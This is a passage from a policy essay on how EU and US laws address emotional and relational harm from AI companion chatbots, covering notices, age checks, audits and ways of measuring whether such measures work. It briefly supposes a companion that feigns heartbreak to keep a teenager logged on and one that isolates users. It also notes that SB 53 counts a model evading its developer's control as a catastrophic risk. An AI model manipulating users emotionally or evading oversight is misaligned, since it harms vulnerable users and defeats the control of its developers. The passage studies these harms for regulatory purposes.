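However, the threshold is high. The list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, although an authority might argue that severe isolation counts as a specific social situation. The man's chatbot told him that a quiet night in was fine, which is unlikely to count as a manipulative technique. A companion that claimed to be heartbroken whenever a teenager tried to log off would be much more likely to meet the threshold.

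Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice for this duty lists harmful manipulation as one such risk, but its description of that risk focuses mainly on influence over large populations or people making high-stakes decisions.

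Europe's revised Product Liability Directive may help individuals more. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury. A court can also presume causation in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone who develops diagnosed depression could therefore have a claim, but losing friends would not alone count as damage to psychological health, because it is not a medical condition.

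### Frontier safety laws and the White House audits

Laws on frontier AI mostly leave out relational harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

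If a million people each lost a friend over seven months, SB 53 would not cover the harm, because it would not be a single incident or fit any of the causes listed in the law. This limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes. It becomes a problem only if a company or politician cites compliance with SB 53 as evidence that a chatbot is safe in general. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also addresses catastrophic harm.

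The audits agreed with the White House may be broader. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, and until then it is unclear whether auditors will examine emotional reliance. Companion companies such as Character.AI and Replika are not part of the agreement, so even a demanding audit would miss some of the products most likely to cause attachment.

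### How a duty turns into a checklist

Companies will put most effort into the duties that are easiest to enforce. In the earlier example, a more affectionate character raised revenue from Wren, the invented app for teenagers, by about $17 per subscriber, or $1.7 million for 100,000 subscribers. Suppose it also isolated 100 more teenagers, and two of them sued and won. Damages would have to average more than about $850,000 per case before the change lost money.

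If Wren forgot a required notice for 10,000 minors, and just one in five could show an injury from it, damages of $1,000 each would come to $2 million. Wren's lawyers would sensibly make sure the notices appeared on time, and might never ask about the character. The numbers are invented, but claims about notices and claims about the character do differ in what a plaintiff can prove.

California's annual count of crisis referrals is also a poor measure of how well a company detects users in crisis. Like OpenAI's data on how often hotline information appears, the count can rise even if the company still misses the same share of real cases. Reporting recall, the share of real cases detected, on a standard set of test conversations would be more informative, though it would still cover only self-harm.

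Checklists are useful because small companies can follow them and officials can check compliance, and lacking a crisis protocol is a serious omission whatever else a company does. But checklists can also lead to the symbolic compliance that Kroll and colleagues found in past disasters. One safeguard is a statute that states a general duty first and treats the listed measures as the minimum, so that a company can't defend a product that isolates its users by showing that it gave the required notices.

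### Do notices and age checks help?

A notice that a chatbot is not human helps users who believe it is. Even the best model in the EUDAIMONIA benchmark often failed to correct people who showed signs of treating it as a real person. But people can also become attached to a chatbot without believing it is human. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and participants in the steering trial grew attached to models they knew were AI.

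Notices might also do harm. A reminder that no human is listening may not help a person who is confiding despair they have told nobody else about. Some of the people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* described safety measures as stigmatising and disempowering. One had filed a disability complaint against OpenAI and described being rerouted into a safety system. These users cared whether a measure preserved their autonomy or felt controlling and shaming. Interviews can't show how common such reactions are, but they are a reason to test the wording of a notice before making it compulsory.

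Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human-like language in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. A notice such as "I'm an AI and I can make mistakes" presents the chatbot as responsible. The notice could instead name the company and state that it earns money from the user's subscription.

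California's SB 243 gives extra protection to users whom the company knows to be minors, so companies have a reason not to find out users' ages. Another California law, AB 1043, addresses this from January 2027 by requiring operating systems and app stores to pass a user's age bracket to apps. An app that receives this signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. The age still comes from whoever sets up the account, so the bracket may be wrong if that person enters a false age.

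Stricter age checks identify more minors but burden more adults. Suppose an app has 21 million users, of whom 10% are minors, and it estimates ages from how people write. If it identifies 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, it will find 1.89 million minors, miss 210,000 and wrongly restrict 945,000 adults. Those adults would have to show identification to regain access to their companion, and the company would hold their proof of identity alongside their most private conversations. The Character.AI auction shows what can happen to such records when a company fails.

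Excluding minors may also move some of them to apps with fewer safeguards. Researchers could study whether this happened after Character.AI's 2025 restriction, and the findings would be substantial evidence on whether bans protect children.

There is little public evidence so far that any of these measures reduces harm. OpenAI's figures on break reminders had no comparison group. A law that requires a notice for everyone makes a proper comparison harder, because a company can't lawfully withhold the notice from some users at random, though it can still randomise the wording and timing.

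Researchers could also compare states:

effect = (change in New York) − (change in a state without the law)

If the share of AI companion users who see a friend each week fell from 60% to 58% in New York and from 60% to 56% in the other state, the estimated effect would be a gain of two percentage points. The method assumes the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also fails if companies show the same notices everywhere, which is often simpler for them than running a version for each state. A legislature could avoid both problems by phasing in a new requirement for randomly chosen groups of users and making companies publish the results for each group.
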